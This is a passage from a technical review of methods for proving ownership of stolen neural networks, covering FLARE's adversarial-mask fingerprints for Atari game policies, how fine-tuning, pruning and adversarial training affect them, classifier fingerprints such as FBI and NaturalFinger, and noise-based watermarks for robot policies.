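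Suppose both policies normally choose "up" in some Pong frame. Under the mask, the owner's policy gives "up" a probability of 5%, while the independent policy still gives it 90%. The first term is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 and the second is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11, so the difference is about 2.89. A mask that misled both policies equally would give a difference of zero. With five independent policies, the owner averages their second terms.

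The formula's second term penalizes a mask for changing an independent policy's action, but this term disappears when the two policies prefer different actions on the unmasked frame. The mask may then push both towards the same wrong action without penalty, so FLARE needs a separate check on each finished mask.

To find a mask that works on nearly every frame, the owner records one episode, picks k frames from it at random and averages their gradients. Tekgul and colleagues had used this averaging for one of their attacks, with the formula

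$$r=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_{s_j}\ell(s_j)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient method with an average gradient instead of a single one. If brightening a pixel would mislead the policy on some frames but not on others, the contributions partly cancel, and the mask keeps the changes that have the same effect on most frames. FLARE uses k = 100 and ε = 0.05. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so this ε is almost 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, far more than the single step that adversarial training usually guards against. Each random choice of 100 frames can give a different mask, so the owner can produce many masks from the same episode.

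### Which masks to keep

Each candidate mask must pass two tests in another episode. Its fooling rate δ, the share of steps on which it changes the action of the owner's policy, has to exceed 0.8. Its non-transferability score has to exceed 0.7:

$$\text{nts}(r)=\delta_r\cdot\max_i\big[1-AA(\pi_V,\pi_i,r)\big],\qquad AA(\pi_V,\pi_i,r)=\frac1N\sum_{t}\mathbb 1\big[a_V(s_t+r)=a_i(s_t+r)\big]$$

Action agreement (AA) is the share of N steps on which two policies choose the same action when given the same masked frames. The agents in these tests had four actions, so two policies choosing at random would agree on about 0.25 of the steps.

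Using the maximum in the score is a weakness. Suppose a mask has a fooling rate of 0.85, and under it the owner's policy agrees with one independent policy on 10% of steps and with the other four on 90%. The score is 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, so the mask passes, even though using it would misidentify four independent policies as copies. Using the minimum instead would give 0.85 × 0.1, or about 0.09, and the mask would fail.

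The maximum is not a simple misprint, since it also appears in Tekgul and Asokan's slides, and the paper's appendix explains the threshold in terms of the lowest agreement among the independent policies, which must be under 0.125 when the fooling rate is 0.8. However, the appendix also gives a reason to doubt that the experiments used the formula as printed. The owner of one MsPacman policy needed 110 episodes to collect ten masks, compared with 10 to 46 for the other policies, and Tekgul and Asokan attribute this to high agreement with "some" independent policies. Under the printed formula, high agreement with some policies would not disqualify a mask as long as agreement with another was low enough.

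Even if the score is as lax as it looks, the loss used to compute the masks still penalises fooling any of the five independent policies. But a mask could fool some of them anyway without the score showing it.

### Testing a suspect

The judge first watches the suspect play one normal episode to learn how long an episode lasts. In each of the next ten episodes, the judge adds one of the ten masks for 40 consecutive steps, starting at a random moment. At 15 actions a second, this takes less than three seconds. The judge gives the owner's policy the same masked frames and calculates the action agreement over the 40 steps. A mask with an agreement of at least 0.5 counts as a vote for "stolen". The judge rules that the policy is stolen if there are at least six such votes out of ten.

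Both policies act on the frames the suspect policy encounters, so their actions can be compared even if the two would have led the game to different states. The judge needs 400 masked frames in total.

The conference slides give a longer window of up to 100 steps. In the paper's tests with a Pong DQN policy, longer windows steadily lowered the score but hardly changed the agreement, so Tekgul and Asokan settled on 40 steps. At that length, the masks cover about 2% of a Pong episode and 4% to 5% of a MsPacman episode. During verification, the impact on the agents' scores was 0.01 or 0.02 in Pong and between 0.18 and 0.28 in MsPacman. (The paper's main text swaps the two games' averages.) A MsPacman agent would therefore play noticeably worse during the test, which could alert a thief who was watching.

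Tekgul and Asokan used a threshold of 0.5 for both games. When they compared thresholds, 0.5 best separated copies from independent policies in Pong, but 0.68 was best in MsPacman.

### Exact copies and independent policies

Tekgul and Asokan tested FLARE on Pong and MsPacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In each game, they trained three victims, the policies a thief would steal, using a different algorithm for each: DQN, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method without PPO's limit on each update. They also trained five independent policies for each of the six victims. Every Pong policy won 21–0. In MsPacman, they made the best policy the victim, since a thief would have most reason to steal it. The A2C victim, for example, averaged 3,316 points, while its independent counterparts averaged between 1,670 and 2,552.

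Agreement between a victim and an exact copy was close to 1. This confirms that the procedure works, but it is an easy test, because networks with the same weights should select the same actions on the same frames.

Avoiding false accusations is harder, but FLARE made none in 90 comparisons. The judge compared each victim with all fifteen independent policies for its game, and the vote was always "independent". One or two masks occasionally reached an agreement of 0.5 with an independent policy, so the majority vote is a useful safeguard.

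But the comparisons leave out the most difficult case, which could arise in a real dispute. An innocent suspect's policy could have been trained with the same algorithm as the victim, without the owner ever having seen it. The owner had used all five independent policies that shared a victim's algorithm to compute and select the masks. The other ten weren't used for this, but they came from different algorithms, and perturbations generally transfer less well between algorithms. Training a sixth independent policy for each victim and keeping it out of the mask search would have tested the missing case.

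### Fine-tuning and pruning

Tekgul and Asokan then modified the stolen copies. To fine-tune a copy, they trained it for up to 200 more episodes at a hundredth of the original learning rate. To prune a copy, they removed between 25% and 90% of the network's weakest connections and then fine-tuned the rest for 200 episodes. The table gives the average agreement, with the impact on the copy's score in brackets.

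| Victim | Fine-tuned, 200 episodes | 25% pruned | 50% pruned | 75% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.94 (0) | 0.94 (0) | 0.91 (0) | 0.67 (0) | 0.28 (1.0) |
| Pong, DQN | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.09 (1.0) | 0.27 (1.0) |
| Pong, PPO | 0.88 (0) | 0.78 (0) | 0.67 (0) | 0.65 (1.0) | 0.71 (1.0) |
| MsPacman, A2C | 0.62 (0) | 0.71 (0.39) | 0.65 (0.03) | 0.72 (0.30) | 0.59 (0.73) |
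| MsPacman, DQN | 0.16 (0.87) | 0.38 (0.79) | 0.00 (0.74) | 0.59 (0.86) | 0.42 (0.71) |
| MsPacman, PPO | 0.25 (0.51) | 0.26 (0.52) | 0.33 (0.57) | 0.31 (0.62) | 0.13 (0.66) |

When the judge fails to recognise a copy, Tekgul and Asokan count this against FLARE only if the modification had an impact of less than 0.4, because a copy that plays badly is of little use. They made 42 modified copies, including those from shorter fine-tuning runs of 50 and 100 episodes. The judge missed 16 of them, but all 16 had an impact of at least 0.4, so by this rule FLARE had no failures.

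The evidence from Pong is good. The judge recognised all nine fine-tuned copies, none of which had lost any points, and pruning prevented recognition only when it also ruined the policy.

The rule matters much more in MsPacman. All fourteen modified copies of the DQN and PPO victims had an impact of 0.4 or more, so FLARE had no well-playing copy to recognise. This is surprising after such cautious fine-tuning, and it suggests that the retraining itself went wrong. A thief who chose better settings might keep the score, and the experiment didn't test whether the masks would still work on that copy. The PPO copy fine-tuned for 100 episodes was right at the limit, with an impact of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.26, and none of the ten masks identified it.

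For the A2C victim in MsPacman, fine-tuning did not reduce the stolen policy's performance, but agreement fell from 0.82 after 50 episodes to 0.75 after 100 and 0.62 after 200. The votes for "stolen" fell from nine to eight to six, the minimum needed for that verdict. The experiment ended at 200 episodes, but if the trend had continued, a few hundred more episodes of ordinary training could have hidden the theft.

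### Why the masks use the full limit

Small retraining steps shift the boundaries where a policy switches actions. A mask that pushes frames only just across a boundary may therefore stop working on a fine-tuned copy. Tekgul and Asokan tested this by replacing FLARE's masks with universal adversarial perturbations, which change frames only as much as needed to cross a boundary.

Tekgul and colleagues had earlier adapted that method to policies. It starts with an empty mask and goes through the recorded frames one by one. Whenever the mask leaves the policy's action unchanged, the method adds the smallest change that would alter the action, then trims the mask to keep it within ε. It stops when the mask changes the action on 95% of frames. The resulting masks were visibly fainter than those from averaged gradients.

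Used as fingerprints, these minimum-distance masks identified exact copies without flagging independent policies as stolen for every victim except the MsPacman DQN. For that victim, no mask within the limit of 0.05 was effective, and larger ones also affected independent policies. The table compares the two kinds of mask on copies fine-tuned for 200 episodes, using only victims whose copies still played well. It counts only frames where the mask changed the victim's action, and separates those where the victim and copy choose the same action without the mask from those where fine-tuning had made their actions differ.

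| Victim | Minimum-distance: same action | FLARE: same action | Minimum-distance: different actions | FLARE: different actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| MsPacman, A2C | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

FLARE's masks did far better than the other method for two of the Pong victims, and the two methods performed about equally in MsPacman. As the last column shows, the mask still drove a Pong policy to the same wrong action as the victim even where fine-tuning had changed what the policy normally did.

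Tekgul and Asokan offer two explanations. One is that FLARE's masks are larger, since they change pixel values by the full 0.05 limit. The other is that FLARE finds frames that look similar but belong to different moments in the policy's plan. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two methods' masks differ in both size and direction. Enlarging the minimum-distance masks to the same limit would show how much size alone contributes.

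### Random actions and Visual Foresight

A thief can also leave the network alone and change how the agent behaves. The simplest trick is to replace some of its actions with random ones. If the copy would otherwise agree with the original on every masked step, and a share p of its actions are random choices among four, the expected agreement is

$$(1-p)+\frac p4=1-\frac34p$$

To bring this below 0.5, the thief would have to randomize more than two thirds of all actions. This fits with what Tekgul and Asokan found: random actions evaded verification only when they also lowered the score. Less randomness would be enough for a copy whose agreement had already dropped, such as the fine-tuned A2C copy in MsPacman, but they did not test fine-tuning and random actions together.

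It would be cheaper to act at random only when the judge is testing. For this, the thief needs a detector, and Tekgul and Asokan tried Visual Foresight. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame from the previous frames and actions. The policy then processes both the frame it received, x, and the predicted frame, x̂. The detector raises an alarm if the resulting action probabilities differ too much:

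$$\left\lVert\pi(\hat x_t)-\pi(x_t)\right\rVert_1>H$$

where H is a fixed threshold. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. In five Atari games, with perturbations of at most 0.003, this preserved good scores even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames.

The prediction relies on earlier frames, which the attacker may have altered too. Lin and colleagues expected this to do little harm, because the attacker computes the perturbations to fool the policy and not the prediction network. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

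The first expectation fails for fixed masks. Tekgul and colleagues attacked a DQN policy in Pong with perturbations of at most 0.01. Visual Foresight restored a perfect score of 21 when they computed a new perturbation for each frame, but the defended policy lost 21–0 when they used one mask from averaged gradients. A pattern that doesn't change between frames is probably easy for the prediction network to reproduce. If the predicted frame also contains the mask, the policy reacts to the predicted and actual frames in the same way, so the detector finds no difference.

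Visual Foresight did not help the thief much against FLARE. It left the agent's normal score intact, but agreement under the masks stayed high. Tekgul and Asokan also tried a version that deliberately chose a poor action after each alarm, which lowered the agreement further but not enough to change the verdict.

A different detector that Tekgul and colleagues had built might do better. It ignores the images and records how often one action follows another in normal play, then raises an alarm when the current pattern departs too far from the usual one. In Pong, it detected all five attacks they tried without a false alarm. However, it was designed for attacks that last a whole episode, and 40 steps may be too few for it to react.

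A thief could also try to remove the masks. In Pong, the diffusion-based defence DP-DQN withstood perturbations slightly larger than FLARE's masks. If a similar denoiser erased the mask before the stolen policy received the frame, the policy would play normally and its actions would differ from those of the misled original. Nobody has tested this combination, but it could be a more serious threat to FLARE than Visual Foresight, and it would not require changing the stolen network.

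### Adversarial training

The most effective way to evade verification was to make the copy resistant to small perturbations. Tekgul and Asokan retrained stolen DQN policies with RADIAL, an adversarial training method. They kept its standard settings and saved both the best version of each copy during retraining and the final one. They then repeated the experiment with victim policies that the owner had trained with RADIAL before computing the masks.

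| Game | Victim | Copy | Impact on score | Agreement | Votes for "stolen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard | Best | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| Pong | Standard | Final | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |
| MsPacman | Standard | Best | −0.16 | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| MsPacman | Standard | Final | 0.39 | 0.29 | 4 of 10 |
| Pong | Robust | Best | 0.0 | 0.84 | 8 of 10 |
| Pong | Robust | Final | 0.0 | 0.89 | 9 of 10 |
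| MsPacman | Robust | Best | 0.15 | 0.61 | 7 of 10 |
| MsPacman | Robust | Final | 0.55 | 0.09 | 1 of 10 |

In Pong, no FLARE mask identified the retrained copy of the standard victim, which still won every point. The copy and the victim had an agreement of 0.04, well below the 0.25 expected from random choices, probably because the copy kept choosing its normal action while the mask pushed the victim away from that action.

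In MsPacman, the judge recognised the best copy by six votes to four. That copy scored higher than the original, so its impact was negative. The final copy escaped recognition with an impact of 0.39, just under the limit of 0.4. FLARE therefore failed by the paper's rule, but the text mentions only the best copy and reports that the thief could not evade verification there.

The limit allows a stolen copy to lose a lot of performance, as Tekgul and Asokan acknowledge. The MsPacman DQN victim averaged 2,620 points. If the worst possible score is close to 0, an impact of 0.39 leaves about 1,600, which is less than any of the five independent DQN policies scored. A thief would be unlikely to sell that copy when the same training run had produced a better one. The commercially relevant result in MsPacman is therefore the one for the best copy, which FLARE identified as stolen by six votes to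 four and would have missed with one vote fewer.

In their conference slides, Tekgul and Asokan say more bluntly than in the paper that FLARE is "not robust against adversarial training" unless the victim is itself adversarially trained.

That exception is the proposed remedy, and it worked well in Pong. When the victim was already robust, retraining the copy with RADIAL no longer changed the copy's reactions much, and agreement stayed at 0.84 or higher. In MsPacman, the judge recognised the best copy but not the final one. This did not count as a failure because the final copy had an impact of 0.55.

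This remedy requires the owner to retrain the policy before releasing it, which gives up a fingerprint's main advantage over a watermark. In the experiment, the thief also used the same method as the owner. A thief who used another form of adversarial training, or allowed larger perturbations in RADIAL, might still shift the policy's reactions, although allowing larger perturbations can lower the policy's normal score.

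### False claims of ownership

An owner might also be dishonest. They could train a mediocre policy, compute masks that mislead almost every policy for the game, and then falsely accuse a competitor of theft. The judge only checks whether the two policies react alike, so these masks would support the accusation.

Time stamps partly prevent this. If owners register their policies and masks in advance, the judge can dismiss a claim registered after the accused party's. *FIT-Print* (2025), a paper on fingerprints for classifiers, points out that an accuser then needs evidence that transfers to other models. In many schemes this is easy to produce, because the accuser can use samples that almost any competent classifier labels correctly with high confidence, so independent models give similar answers. *FIT-Print* attributes the weakness mostly to untargeted fingerprints and proposes targeted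 ones. FLARE's masks are also untargeted, because they may push the owner's policy to any wrong action.

Tekgul and Asokan simulated a dishonest accuser by computing masks without the term that protects independent policies and skipping the non-transferability score. The accuser's policy was the independent policy that behaved most like the victim. At the normal mask size of 0.05, these false masks produced an agreement with the victim of 0.45 for A2C and 0.37 for DQN in Pong, and 0.00 for A2C and 0.23 for DQN in MsPacman.

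For PPO in Pong, agreement with the victim was 0.56, above the threshold, and the votes were tied at five each. Under a strict reading of the voting rule, the victim would not be judged stolen, although Tekgul and Asokan treat the case as a successful false claim. The other independent PPO policies did worse, with the same average agreement but an average of six votes for "stolen". Larger masks made false claims against the PPO victim more convincing. At a mask size of 0.5, agreement was 0.78, with eight votes for "stolen".

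Tekgul and Asokan recommend that the judge reject any mask larger than a set limit. This helps against the larger masks but not in the Pong PPO case, where the false claim already succeeds with a mask of normal size. For such cases, they suggest that the judge train or find other independent PPO policies and reject the claim if the masks identify all of them as copies. This check is sensible but could be expensive, since people steal good policies because they are expensive to train. The standard is also weak, because the judge would not reject a claim even if the masks wrongly identified four out of five independent policies as copies.

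The PPO result also makes it more important to run the missing test on a new policy trained with the same algorithm. Masks made from one Pong PPO policy without deliberate protection against transfer affected other Pong PPO policies in a similar way. An honest owner's masks are protected against transfer to five known policies, but they may still transfer to a sixth.

These figures also suggest that each mask provides less evidence than its 40 steps imply. At the largest mask size, agreement with the Pong A2C victim averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.49. Four masks with complete agreement and six with none would produce that spread. The spread at the normal size was almost as extreme. Most likely, a mask makes each policy repeat a single action for the whole window, so two policies match on nearly every step or on hardly any.

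If so, the judge has something closer to ten observations than 400. With four actions, two unrelated policies would land on the same one about a quarter of the time. If the ten masks gave independent results, the chance of six or more matches would be

$$\sum_{m=6}^{10}\binom{10}{m}\left(\frac14\right)^m\left(\frac34\right)^{10-m}\approx0.02$$

or about 2%. But the results need not be independent. If all ten masks pushed the owner's policy to the same action, an innocent policy that happened to favour that action under masks could match every time. FLARE's selection of masks is meant to reduce this risk, and a judge could check for it by looking at which actions the masks produce.

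### Copying by imitation

All the thieves in these experiments started with the stolen network. A thief may instead train a new network to imitate the policy, as Chen, Guo and colleagues did, and FLARE has not been shown to identify such copies. Tekgul and Asokan tried to reproduce the imitation attack, could not obtain copies that played well, and left the question for future work.

Either result is plausible. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on an imitation could also mislead the original when the two shared a training algorithm, so an imitation may inherit some of the original's weaknesses. But if an imitation is trained on normal play, its training data doesn't include the original's reactions to a mask. The same problem affects hidden signals that an owner adds on purpose. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* reports that, in robot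 tests, its signal did not carry over to a network trained to imitate the marked policy's actions.

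## Identification by ordinary inputs and by added signals

FLARE identifies a policy by its reactions to an artificial mask. Research on image classifiers suggests that ordinary inputs can also work, since a few hundred unmodified photographs are usually enough to identify which classifier a disguised copy came from. The owner of a robot policy can also add a secret signal to the robot's movements. Two recent such signals are easy to detect, but they disappear if a thief runs the stolen network with a new source of random numbers.

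### Recognising a classifier by its mistakes

In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) made 1,046 variants of 35 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For example, they fine-tuned or pruned a classifier, or compressed each picture before the classifier received it. They kept only variants that lost less than 15% of the original's accuracy.

If the owner already has every variant that the suspect model could be, the owner can identify it by elimination. The owner submits the photograph that should rule out the most candidates, discards every candidate whose answer differs from the suspect's, and repeats. This took at most three photographs when testing a suspicion about one particular model, and at most five without a prior suspicion. The method sometimes confused two variants of the same original, but it always found the right original.

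A real thief can choose settings that the owner has never tried, and then no candidate may match exactly. For this case Maho and colleagues measure how similar two models' answers are. In the version that worked best, they record only whether each answer is right or wrong. If Y is the original's record and Z the suspect's, the distance between them is

$$D=1-\frac{I(Y;Z)}{\min\big(H(Y),H(Z)\big)}$$

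The entropy H measures how unpredictable a record is, and the mutual information I measures how much one record helps predict the other. Suppose the original gets half of the photographs right. An unrelated model that also gets half right, and whose mistakes are independent of the original's, has a distance of 1. A copy whose record matches the original's on 90% of the photographs has a distance of about 0.47, and an exact copy has a distance of 0.

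The photographs must be moderately hard to classify, because almost every good classifier labels easy ones correctly, and even a slightly modified copy of the original may label very hard ones differently. The table shows the share of unknown variants that the method recognised when it wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models. IP-Guard, an earlier method, uses computed images close to the boundary where the original's output changes.

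| Images | 100 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% that the original gets right, 70% wrong | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Photographs on which known models disagree most | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| IP-Guard's computed images | 66.9% | 72.7% |

IP-Guard did as well as FBI on pruned models and models with reduced numerical precision. It did much worse on randomized smoothing, which combines a classifier's answers on several noisy copies of a picture, because smoothing distorts the boundaries that IP-Guard depends on.

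Identifying the original among 30 known models was harder, with a success rate of 81.3% using 100 photographs and 91.8% using 500. With more than about 300 photographs, the method failed only by giving no answer.

A false-positive rate of 5% is too high to support an accusation of theft by itself. The 35 models tested were also off-the-shelf. Training one design several times would have been a harder test, because the resulting models might make more similar mistakes. Maho and colleagues say fingerprints can't replace watermarks, because no fingerprint formally guarantees which model is being tested. They also note that their method can't handle classifiers that are almost always right.

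### Generated pictures that separate copies from other models

Instead of searching for revealing photographs, Yang and Lai (2023), in *NaturalFinger*, generate them with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which has learned to tell generated pictures from real ones. Yang and Lai leave both networks unchanged and adjust the list of numbers to reduce

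$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{copies}}+\mathcal L_{\text{independent}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{discriminator}}$$

The first term is small when eight models representing stolen copies all give the picture its original label. The second is small when eight independent models all give it a specific different label. The third penalises pictures that the discriminator classifies as fake, with λ set to 0.5. One of the resulting pictures shows a greenish bird, which one group of models labels a bird and the other a frog.

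Yang and Lai tested 100 such pictures on 154 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The classifiers included 63 that were either the original or its copies, and 91 independent models. NaturalFinger scored 0.91, and MetaV, the next best method, scored 0.78.

A suspect counts as stolen if the share of pictures on which it gives the expected label exceeds a threshold. This score is the average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the lower of two rates: the share of copies recognised and the share of independent models cleared. It therefore does not mean that 91% of the verdicts were right. NaturalFinger classified every model correctly over part of the threshold range.

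Three additions to the basic method together raised the score from 0.79 to 0.91. Choosing the independent models' label with the fast gradient method, which finds a wrong label that the models can easily be pushed towards, raised it to 0.84 on its own. Transforming the pictures during the search, so that they don't depend on fine details, raised it to 0.86. The discriminator penalty added only 0.01 on its own, but removing it from the full method lowered the score to 0.87. Five other types of GAN gave similar results.

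Adversarial training, which defeated FLARE in Pong, only slightly reduced the copies' match with NaturalFinger's pictures, but it cut the match to zero for IP-Guard and MetaV, which use adversarial or noisy images. NaturalFinger also recognised models trained to imitate the original's answers.

The main weakness of the test is that the copies and the independent models learned from different halves of the training data. The pictures may therefore show which data a model learned from rather than which model it came from. Models from two companies that train on the same public data would be harder to tell apart, and Yang and Lai did not test this case.

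A detector built to catch suspicious inputs flagged only 0.3% of NaturalFinger's pictures. But it was trained on noise and fast-gradient images, so a thief who expected generated pictures could train a better one.

### Surviving modification and staying unique

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, show that recognising modified copies conflicts with clearing independent models. They start with a picture that the owner's model labels confidently, and use the Carlini–Wagner method to find the smallest change δ that alters the label. Since this change only just crosses the boundary between two labels, like the minimum-distance masks compared with FLARE's, they enlarge it by a factor τ, which must satisfy

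$$1+\frac{2\epsilon}{c\,\lVert\delta\rVert}\;<\;\tau\;<\;\frac{m}{2L\,\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

The lower limit keeps the new label stable in modified copies. It rises with ε, the most a modification can shift the model's outputs, and falls with c, which measures how steeply the model's preference changes at the boundary. The upper limit ensures that independent models still give the original label. In this limit, m is the smallest lead they give the original label over any other label, and L is the fastest rate at which their outputs can change.

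Suppose δ has length 1, ε is 0.5, c is 2, m is 8 and L is 2. Then τ must be between 1.5 and 2. If heavier modification raises ε to 1.2, the lower limit becomes 2.2, and no value of τ meets both conditions.

A guarantee would require the worst values over every possible copy and every independent model, but Yang and colleagues estimate them from six of each. With strict estimates, no picture satisfied both limits. Looser estimates left 11 usable fingerprints, median values left 56, and the loosest estimates left 1,158.

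They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more fingerprints than a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.848 with 11 fingerprints, 0.957 with 56 and 0.896 with 1,158. The version that works well therefore uses typical values instead of worst cases, so it loses the guarantee for any single fingerprint.

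On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.979 for fine-tuned copies and 0.983 for adversarially trained ones, but only 0.756 for distilled ones. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the original's answers, and the new network's decision boundaries can differ from the original's.

Yang and colleagues also tested AKH, a method that uses unaltered images the owner's model gets wrong. Its AUC was 0.851 on handwritten digits and 0.723 on CIFAR-10, falling to 0.627 for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies. These results are much less encouraging for natural fingerprints than FBI's, but the two methods aren't directly comparable. FBI also uses images that the original model gets right, and it was tested on a dataset with far more classes.

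### Unusual actions in harmless states

An owner who is willing to retrain a policy can add a watermark, an unusual behaviour that helps identify it. Behzadan and Hsu did this in 2019, but their watermark appeared only in a separate environment, which a thief could recognise as a test. In *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) instead used states from the normal task where the choice of action hardly matters. They checked that the agent could still finish with a good score after taking any of the other actions, then gave the policy extra reward for choosing one of them.

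To test a suspect policy, the judge puts it in the first marked state, collects 10,000 actions to estimate how often it chooses each one, and continues through the sequence of marked states. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the test recognised 96.7% of marked policies and wrongly flagged 4.2% of others. In LunarLander, a landing game, the rates were 100% and 1.6%. Most marks survived fine-tuning, and the weakest result was 83%, for Cart-Pole policies that had received the watermark after their original training.

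### Coloured noise in a robot's movements

CoNoCo, the watermark that Amir and colleagues developed, requires no control over the robot or its surroundings. It is designed for policies that add random variation to a preferred action:

$$a_k=\mu(o_k)+\Sigma(o_k)\,W_k$$

Here μ is the preferred action for the observation o, Σ sets the size of the variation, and W is random noise. W is normally white noise, in which each value is independent of the one before. CoNoCo generates W from a secret key and filters it so that it varies mostly within a secret band of frequencies, which makes it "coloured" noise.

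After rescaling, each action on its own has exactly the same probabilities as before. But successive actions are now related, so the robot may not perform as well. In a pendulum-balancing task, one choice of band did interfere with performance, and Amir and colleagues had to choose a lower one.

Anyone with the key can recreate W and look for it in the robot's recorded movement, G. The motors and the robot's weight distort the signal, so the detector uses coherency, which works like a correlation at a single frequency f:

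$$C(f)=\frac{S_{WG}(f)}{\sqrt{S_{WW}(f)\,S_{GG}(f)}}$$

The terms in the denominator are the power of each signal at that frequency, and the numerator measures how consistently the two vary together. If the robot responds linearly and its dynamics don't change, its body only scales and delays each frequency by a fixed amount. Dividing by the power cancels the scaling, and taking the absolute value of C removes the effect of the delay. With interference from the robot's ordinary movements and the camera,

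$$\lvert C(f)\rvert^2=\frac{R}{R+1}$$

where R is the power of the watermark divided by the power of everything else. If the two are equal, |C| is about 0.71. Real robots meet these assumptions only roughly, which weakens the signal. The detector also tries a range of playback speeds, because the camera and the policy run on separate clocks.

Amir and colleagues tested CoNoCo on a small wheeled robot that drove to random points. They used motion capture to make 40 recordings, each lasting 50 seconds and covering about 1,000 actions. CoNoCo was among the best methods at detecting the watermark, and the marked robot performed as well as before. In simulation, detection was nearly perfect even from rendered video. An alternative signal made of several sine waves was equally easy to detect, but it couldn't identify the owner because the detector also found it when using the wrong key.

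The camera had a fixed, unobstructed view in all of these tests. CoNoCo also requires a policy with random variation, so it wouldn't work on a deterministic DQN policy.

A thief who found the secret band could filter it out. Amir and colleagues argue that this would damage the robot's movements, and they show large distortions for an artificial policy with 60% of its signal inside the band. But they also advise owners to choose a band that the policy hardly uses, where filtering would do much less damage. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* reports a test of a simpler signal made of sine waves between 1 and 2 Hz. Filtering that band cut the detection score by about 90% while changing the robot's actions only slightly.

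### Secret starting numbers for robot actions

The watermark that the same paper proposes, in June 2026, avoids adding a signal directly to the actions. Many robot models start with a list of random numbers z and turn it into a short series of movements. The owner mixes z with a second list r, generated from a secret key:

$$z'=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;z+\beta r$$

If both lists follow the standard bell curve, so does the mixture. In the experiments β was 1, so the secret list completely replaced the random one, but in at most five series of movements per attempt at a task.

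The paper concludes that nobody without the key can tell marked noise from ordinary noise. But its description of the experiments mentions four tones between 1 and 2 Hz. If r was built from so few tones, its numbers could not all be independent, and a statistical test might reveal the pattern.

To check a suspect, the judge records the commands y that reach the robot's motors and searches for the starting numbers most likely to have produced them:

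$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\;\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert F(z;o)-y\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

F gives the commands that the owner's model would send after observing o. The second term favours typical random numbers, and is needed because one of the robots uses only 7 of the model's 32 outputs, which means many different lists would fit. The judge then measures how well the recovered list matches r, compares the result with 32 decoy keys, and adds up the scores from several attempts. Since the formula includes o, the judge needs to know what the robot observed as well as what it did.

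The researchers tested the vision-language-action model π0.5, described earlier, and LingBot-VA, a world-action model, which predicts how the scene will change before choosing its actions. Each model controlled a single-arm and a two-arm robot in simulation. With 16 attempts (rollouts), the true-positive rate was 1.00 at a 1% false-positive rate in all four combinations of model and robot. The watermark changed task success by −4 to +7 percentage points.

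Scoring several rollouts together makes detection much more reliable. In the weakest combination, a single rollout had an AUC of 0.85. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to detecting about 19% of marked rollouts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Using sixteen independent rollouts quadruples the separation between marked and unmarked scores, which raises detection above 99.9% at the same false-positive rate.

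The 1% rate comes from testing wrong keys on marked policies. Testing the right key on unmarked policies gave a false-positive rate of 2.4% in one of the four combinations. A dishonest accuser could also try keys until one matched, which would take about 1,000 guesses at one threshold the researchers examined. Registering keys in advance, as with FLARE's masks, would help here too.

The signal survived fine-tuning in all four combinations, as long as the model still used the secret numbers. Pruning 30% of the weights lowered detection to 56% in one combination and had no effect in the others. Strong smoothing or random jitter lowered detection for π0.5 on the single-arm robot to below 20%, even with 64 rollouts, while the robot still succeeded in about 95% of its tasks.

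The hidden watermark did not pass to student networks trained by imitation. The AUC for recognising these students was 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, which is no better than chance. Because the secret numbers look random, they leave no consistent pattern for a student to learn.

A less hidden version picks one of 20 to 160 fixed adjustments to the starting numbers according to the robot's current position. The same situation then tends to produce the same slight bias, which the student learns. This version had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.87 in students, but it is easier to discover and allows far fewer distinct keys.

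### What each method requires

| Method | What the judge records | Control over the test | Change before or during use | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Labels | Submits ordinary photographs | None | At most 5 images for known variants, 100 to 500 for unknown ones |
| NaturalFinger | Labels | Submits generated pictures | None | 100 images |
| Analytical fingerprinting | Labels | Submits altered pictures | None | 56 images in the CIFAR-10 test |
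| Temporal watermark | Actions | Puts the agent in chosen states | Retraining | 10,000 actions per marked state |
| CoNoCo | Video or motion capture | None | Secret noise during use | About 1,000 actions, or 25 to 50 seconds |
| Vision-language-action watermark | Motor commands and observations | Authorised audit of the robot | Secret starting numbers during use | 16 rollouts |

CoNoCo is the only one of these methods that works without the operator's cooperation. But its signal, like that of the vision-language-action watermark, is in the random numbers, not the network, so if a thief copies the network's weights and supplies new random numbers, the copy won't carry the signal. These two watermarks are therefore better suited to catching a customer who resells a sealed product than a thief with full access to the network, which is the case FLARE addresses. The temporal watermark and the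 three fingerprints depend on the network's own behaviour, so they can still work after such a theft.

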